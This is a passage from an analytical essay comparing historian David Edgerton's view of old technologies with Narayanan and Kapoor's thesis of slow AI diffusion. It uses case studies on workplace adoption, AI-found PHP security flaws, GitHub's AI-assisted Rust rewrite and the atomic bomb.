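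Rapid progress in AI therefore does not refute them, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities keep improving quickly. They told readers who warmed to the essay after a disappointing model release that this was a misunderstanding of it. The thesis is compatible with fast progress, which is a strength now that AI can do much more than it could in early 2025. But this also makes the thesis hard to test soon, and the guide describes its core as almost tautological.

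Narayanan and Kapoor's argument clearly resembles Edgerton's, but they do not name him among their sources in the guide. They credit the classic theory of the diffusion of innovations and recent writers such as Jeffrey Ding, who studies how the spread of technology affects competition between great powers. They also start with a new method and trace how it spreads, whereas a use-centred historian would start with what the law firm already uses, most of which is old, and ask what the new tool adds.

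*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation built on similar ideas. The paper sorts people by whether they take AI's transformative potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many chief executives of AI companies take only the potential seriously, while people who want to protect existing professions and institutions from disruption tend to take only the obstacles seriously. The missing quadrant consists of people who take both seriously.

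Kapoor and his colleagues give the example of an enthusiast who predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic who replies that clinical trials will still take years. They think the sceptic is right about the trials but should also ask whether trials could be faster. If institutions can shorten a delay once they understand it, the length of past delays is a weaker basis for forecasts.

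It also separates them from Edgerton politically. They give resistance to self-driving cars as an example of the status quo blocking progress, because they consider the cars safer than human drivers. Edgerton defended the public's right to reject most new techniques.

### Three arguments that writers merge

Much of the writing against AI hype does not distinguish between three arguments: that past hype was wrong, that new techniques spread slowly, and that widely used things may matter little. Different evidence would count against each.

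Edgerton argues that past hype was wrong, but so do many others. Gardner, for instance, describes breakthroughs that stalled, contrary to what experts expected. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) instead considers the recurring fear that new tools will weaken people's minds, which goes back to Socrates on writing. The paper calls the base rate for such fears informative, but accepts that AI may differ in kind because earlier tools mostly left the reasoning to people.

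The argument from slow spread comes only partly from Edgerton. He gives examples, such as steam power and electricity, but no general theory of why techniques spread slowly. His book also includes an example of fast spread, the DDT campaign against malaria in India. The account of stages and speed limits comes from Narayanan and Kapoor and from earlier diffusion theorists.

Edgerton's most distinctive argument of the three is that widely used things may matter little. Kaul does not use it. If every office worker began using AI for hours a day next year, the argument from slow spread would be seriously weakened, but a follower of Edgerton could still ask how much better the work was than it would have been without AI.

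The arguments can also conflict. Someone who thinks AI is like nuclear power expects it to disappoint, while someone who thinks it is spreading slowly, as electricity did, expects enormous changes later. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in the second sentence of their essay, whereas Edgerton dismissed the same comparison as public relations when the head of Google made it. A critic who cites all these arguments together leaves unclear whether they expect AI to matter late or hardly at all.

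### The reply from those who expect rapid change

The best published reply to the argument from slow spread is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from high-stakes decisions, such as criminal risk assessment, where institutions mostly still use decades-old statistical methods. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a sepsis-detection tool that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

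The AI Futures Project answers that this evidence comes from the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the speed. A hospital needed meetings, contracts and training before it could use a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing. Because AI is general and in some ways resembles a person, people can consult it at work much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, often without asking their institution.

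The two sides cite very different figures for doctors' use of chatbots. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from 2023. The survey questions evidently differed, and neither figure measures whether patients received better treatment.

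Narayanan and Kapoor also stress how few working hours people spent with AI in 2024. The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. If heavy use does not prove that a technique is important, Edgerton would have to agree that a lightly used technique may still be important.

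Historical evidence is weakest against the group's argument about AI companies. These companies are lightly regulated, skilled with AI and eager to use it, so the usual obstacles hardly apply to them. If they automate their own research, capabilities could rise very fast before hospitals or law firms have changed at all. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, which is a partial precedent, but people still did most of the thinking.

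Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that the important obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement. By November 2026 Kapoor and his colleagues were testing for it. In the first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. However, AI companies already rely on their models for a growing share of their own research.

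The AI Futures Project's case is weakest on how AI would spread from the laboratory to everyone else. The group suggests that superintelligent systems could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, and cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. But officials who use AI often may not let it rewrite their rules. The group also accepts that industry will be harder to change where it needs robots and rebuilt factories. Its reply is therefore strongest for work that people do on computers.

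### Which property carries the comparison

Both sides compare AI with older technologies but seldom specify what the cases have in common. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) propose asking three questions about each technology: where in human activity it acts, by what principle it organises things there, and what mechanism makes it work. The three work at Google and are interested in AI's effects on culture rather than the speed of change, but their method also applies to forecasts of speed. The telegraph shows why the first question matters. It shortened the time between an event and its report in journalism, while in commodity markets it reorganised trading and gave rise to modern speculation.

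They also separate structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on what people and institutions do. The printing press was bound to produce thousands of identical copies, but the split in the Catholic Church also depended on vernacular translations and the protection of local princes.

Edgerton's comparison of AI with nuclear power is a good reason to distrust AI's promoters, who, like those of nuclear power, need money from investors and governments. It is a poor guide to how cheap or common AI will become, because every reactor is expensive to build, whereas a company can copy a finished AI model for almost nothing.

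The comparison between AI and electricity holds in part. Factory owners had to buy motors and rearrange their buildings before they gained much from electric power. An office that already has computers can start using a chatbot the same day, so the delay from installing equipment mostly disappears, except where AI needs robots. The delay from reorganising work may well remain, because a firm still has to decide who checks the output and who is responsible for mistakes.

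That remaining delay is largely contingent in Qadri and her colleagues' sense. A government can speed up approvals, and a new firm can organise itself around AI from the start instead of waiting for an old one to change. Lawmakers can also lengthen the delay by tightening the rules after an accident.

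## Three cases that test the comparison

### AI at work

Surveys can measure how quickly offices take up AI. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) report that 33 per cent of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs in mid-2024, and 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Companies are further behind, with 24 per cent of American businesses with employees using AI by October 2026, up from 10 per cent a year earlier. Part of that increase comes from a change in the question. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI used in any business function, not only in producing goods or services, and the share came out at 17 per cent.

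The figures for workers and firms can differ so much because a firm with three employees counts as much as one with 30,000. Workers can also use a chatbot even if their employer has not adopted one.

Esposito and Zhang compare AI with older technologies by counting the years from each one's "first usable product". They start from the personal computers of 1977, the opening of the commercial internet in 1995, and GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in February 2019. They also date the arrival of a mass-market standard to the IBM PC in 1981 for personal computers and to ChatGPT in November 2022 for AI.

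| Technique | Share of workers using it | Years since first usable product | Years since mass-market standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 33% (mid-2024) | 5 | 1.5 |
| Generative AI | 45% (spring 2026) | 7 | 3.5 |
| Computer | 25% (1984) | 7 | 3 |
| Computer | 46% (1993) | 16 | 12 |
| Internet | 16% (1997) | 2 | – |
| Internet | 42% (2001) | 6 | – |

If we count from GPT-2, AI has spread about as fast as the internet and more than twice as fast as the computer. If we count from ChatGPT, AI took three and a half years to reach a share that computers reached twelve years after the IBM PC. Counting AI from ChatGPT but the internet from 1995 also puts AI well ahead of the internet, though that compares the release of a hit product with the opening of a network.

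GPT-2 is a doubtful starting point and probably makes AI adoption look slower than it was. People did useful work on the computers that shops sold in 1977, whereas GPT-2's text soon became incoherent, and hardly anyone used it at work. The computer figures may also overstate PC use, because the Census Bureau asked about any computer at work, which would include terminals connected to a mainframe. Electric motors are harder to compare because the figure for them measures horsepower rather than people. They supplied a tenth of American factory power eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened in 1896.

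By either measure, AI has reached workers at least about as fast as the internet did. That is strong evidence against a forecast that AI will take decades to reach most offices, but it doesn't show how much difference AI makes.

The evidence on that question is much weaker. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI is beginning to raise American productivity, but he writes in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) that the signs "are debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with the accompanying stock market boom, but those figures measure spending on AI rather than what its users gain from it.

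Furman had estimated in July that AI might have added roughly half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to the Chinese journalist 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*. Output per hour had grown by 2.1 per cent a year over that period, compared with the figure of about 1.5 per cent that Syverson (2026) gives for the 2010s in *Understanding AI and Productivity*. The difference adds up to roughly 4 per cent over the period, so AI would account for about an eighth of it. Half a per cent is also about a tenth of Fogel's upper estimate for the railways in 1890, although the two measures differ and American railways were by then sixty years old.

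Economists disagree about what the rest of the increase means. Fortune (2026) reports that output per hour has risen while total factor productivity, or how efficiently the economy turns all its inputs into output, has hardly grown, and compares this with the early computer and internet boom of the 1990s. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concludes in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the current figures look nothing like that boom. Federal Reserve staff take a middle position in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI, but expect large and lasting effects from AI later.

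A small average can hide large differences between firms. In July Furman described three groups of firms. Perhaps a tenth had worked out how to use AI and gained a lot. Others had become temporarily less productive because they were paying people to find uses for it. Most had not really adopted it. If he is right, the average is low mainly because few firms use AI well, which supports the argument from slow spread more than the view that AI matters little. Employment figures cannot yet show which is right. Esposito and Zhang found no link between an industry's exposure to language models and its job gains or losses up to early 2026, but they point out that slow diffusion and no effect would look the same in payroll data.

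AI reached workers quickly because they already had most of the equipment they needed, whereas manufacturers had to redesign their factories for electric motors, as Rinehart (2026) told the Senate banking committee. In Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, which is more than was spent in the railway boom, relative to the size of the economy. But AI companies and their suppliers build the data centres, and a law firm can use them over its existing internet connection.

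Checking AI output still takes time. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gives a task to AI only if the computing and the worker's time to review and correct the result together cost less than doing the task by hand. If a task takes an hour by hand and the AI's version takes twenty minutes to check, even free AI saves only forty minutes. More reliable models can shorten the checking, so this obstacle may shrink faster than the need to rebuild a factory did.

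### Old software

PHP, a programming language that Rasmus Lerdorf released in 1995, is a good example of the persistence that Edgerton describes. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that, by some estimates, more than 70 per cent of websites still used PHP in October 2026. That month, the PHP project issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could allow an outsider to run code on a server without logging in. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline the day the project issued the fixes.

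Several teams found the flaws in PHP using tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, although Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, credits an OpenAI model with the discovery. An outside audit had already led PHP's developers to one of the flaws in 2024, but they could not agree on a fix. Each option risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers new ways to overload servers, or forcing many extension authors to change their code. Nobody yet knew how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server, and the few people who understood that part of PHP were busy, so the work stalled.

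The AI-assisted audits showed how serious the problem was. A researcher reported the flaws on 11 August, the PHP Foundation made them its top priority, and the fixes came out ten weeks later. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might still never receive a patch, because the project no longer updates older versions. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the project fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one that an incomplete October fix had left open.

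AI therefore sped up the search for flaws much more than it sped up repairs. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that PHP's security depends on "a small group of volunteers and PHP Foundation contractors". A member of this group has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team decides on it. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation asks the organisations that depend on the language to help.

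PHP's share of websites does not show how significant it is. If Lerdorf had never written it, people would have built their sites in something else, just as they would have used punched cards and human calculators in a world without computers. But the number of sites using it matters a great deal for security, where the concern is what happens if most of them fail in the same week.

GitHub's rebuild of its Copilot agent software went much faster. Copilot is GitHub's AI coding assistant, and the agent software runs its sessions, tools and calls to AI models. GitHub moved this software from the programming language TypeScript to another language, Rust, in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines, and no person read all of them. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the engineer in charge, Stephen Toub, estimated the move took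 about $120,000 in AI use and three weeks of his own time. He thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub promoted this as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages.

The social saving is the extra cost of doing the same work by the best other means, and estimating it requires some assumptions. If the team would have had six engineers working for eighteen months, at $300,000 a year each, the rebuild would have cost $2.7 million. The actual cost comes to $450,000, counting the AI bill, about $30,000 for Toub's three weeks, and allowing a full year of one engineer's time for the colleagues' help. The saving is then $2.25 million. With a team of four for one year, the saving would be $750,000, and with a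 team of eight for two years, about $4.4 million.

However, GitHub would probably not have done the work without AI. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes such a rewrite in its summary as one that "wasn't affordable before agents", and *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub as writing that agents made "an entire category of project feasible". In that case, the alternative was to keep the TypeScript version, which worked. If GitHub would not have paid $2.7 million for the Rust version, it was worth less than that to the company, and the gain was less than $2.25 million. If it was worth $1 million, for instance, the gain was $550,000. The social saving overstates the gain here for the same reason it does when cheap fares attract new passengers.

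Users may not notice much of the gain either, as often happens with good maintenance. GitHub's own tests show the new version running at least three times as fast. But according to Willison (2026), people who used Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, barely noticed when Jarred Sumner moved it to Rust using $165,000 worth of AI.

Some engineers doubted that AI could do this kind of work quickly. When Microsoft advertised a goal of a million lines per engineer per month, van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. Sumner's agents have since converted about 535,000 lines in eleven days, which is faster than Microsoft's goal. Van Deursen's doubt is still partly justified for the old systems of banks and governments, which may lack good tests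 and contain code that nobody there understands.

Rewriting a program suits AI because the old version shows what the new one should do, and tests can compare the two. GitHub also controlled its own code and could release the new version piece by piece. PHP's developers, by contrast, had to consider extensions maintained by other people and servers they didn't run. Agents could perhaps have written each possible fix in a day, but the developers would still have had to choose one and persuade everyone to install it.

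### AI as maintainer and inventor

Edgerton observes that most technical people maintain things. This has usually counted against forecasts of rapid change, because maintenance takes time that could go into something new. If AI does the maintenance, people could use that time for new work. The GitHub case is a small example, since the rest of the team kept adding features during the rebuild.

AI is also beginning to do some of the inventing. Claude now writes most of the code at Anthropic, its developer. But this measures how much Claude is used, and writing code is only part of research.

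A follower of Edgerton would ask how much slower the research would have been without AI. Suppose Claude does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. If Claude's share is 25 per cent, the research takes 75 per cent as long, so it goes about 1.33 times as fast. At 50 per cent it would go twice as fast, and at 90 per cent ten times as fast. The calculation is crude, because AI may also speed up the work that people lead, while supervision and experiments on scarce chips take time. But it shows why early increases in AI's share make little difference to the pace, while later ones could make a large difference.

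Carollo and colleagues think AI already seems to be speeding up research in general. They cite a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Edgerton's claim that societies must reject most inventions would apply even more strongly if AI produced many more of them. Somebody would have to decide which ones to build and which to trust, and PHP's small security team shows how that can become the slowest step. His test of significance also does not depend on who does the work. His case would be weaker in any forecast that relies on how long past techniques took to develop or spread, because people did the inventing and maintaining in all those cases, and the time they took partly reflects how fast people work.

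### The atomic bomb

In *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton judges nuclear weapons, like the V-2, by what they achieve for their cost. His figures imply that the atomic bomb cost about $2 billion, and he thinks long-range rockets made some sense only once they could carry hydrogen bombs.

In 1945 ordinary bombing was still a fairly close alternative to the atomic bomb. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated after the war that 220 B-29s with ordinary bombs could have done the same physical damage to Hiroshima, and 125 the same damage to Nagasaki. The American air force had already sent more than 300 against Tokyo in a single night. Measured only by the damage to those two cities, the first atomic bombs were a poor return on $2 billion, though historians still argue about how far they hastened Japan's surrender. But the first full test of a hydrogen bomb, in 1952, released roughly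 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, and no fleet of ordinary bombers could match that.

Counting users understates the importance of nuclear weapons, because rare use and slow spread don't limit the harm they could do. Only two have been used in war, both in August 1945. Five states had tested one by the end of 1964, and nine have them today. A single war between two of those nine could kill hundreds of millions of people.

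Eighty years without another nuclear attack is less reassuring than it seems. If, for illustration, the chance of a nuclear war in any year were 0.5 per cent, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would be about 67 per cent, so the quiet record would be unsurprising. If such a war would kill 500 million people, the average loss would still be 2.5 million deaths a year, about twice the number who die on the world's roads.

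Edgerton's test, unlike a count of users, can include a rare but very large danger such as nuclear war. The difference a technique makes must then be averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, so the result depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Economic historians who estimate a social saving usually take the quantity from a single year, as Fogel did with the freight of 1890. That method would usually miss the danger of nuclear war, because in nearly every year there are no nuclear attacks. It is also hard to specify what would have happened without the bomb. If fear of it prevented a third world war, a world without it might have been bloodier.

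The same reasoning applies to dangers from AI. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as the contracts and training a hospital needs, delay ordinary customers much more than they delay criminals. A few teams with AI tools found the flaws in PHP. If criminals had found them first, it would not have mattered that three quarters of American businesses did not use AI. The bomb spread slowly largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and governments worked to restrict them. Training a leading AI model is also expensive, which limits how many groups can do it, but anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it easily.
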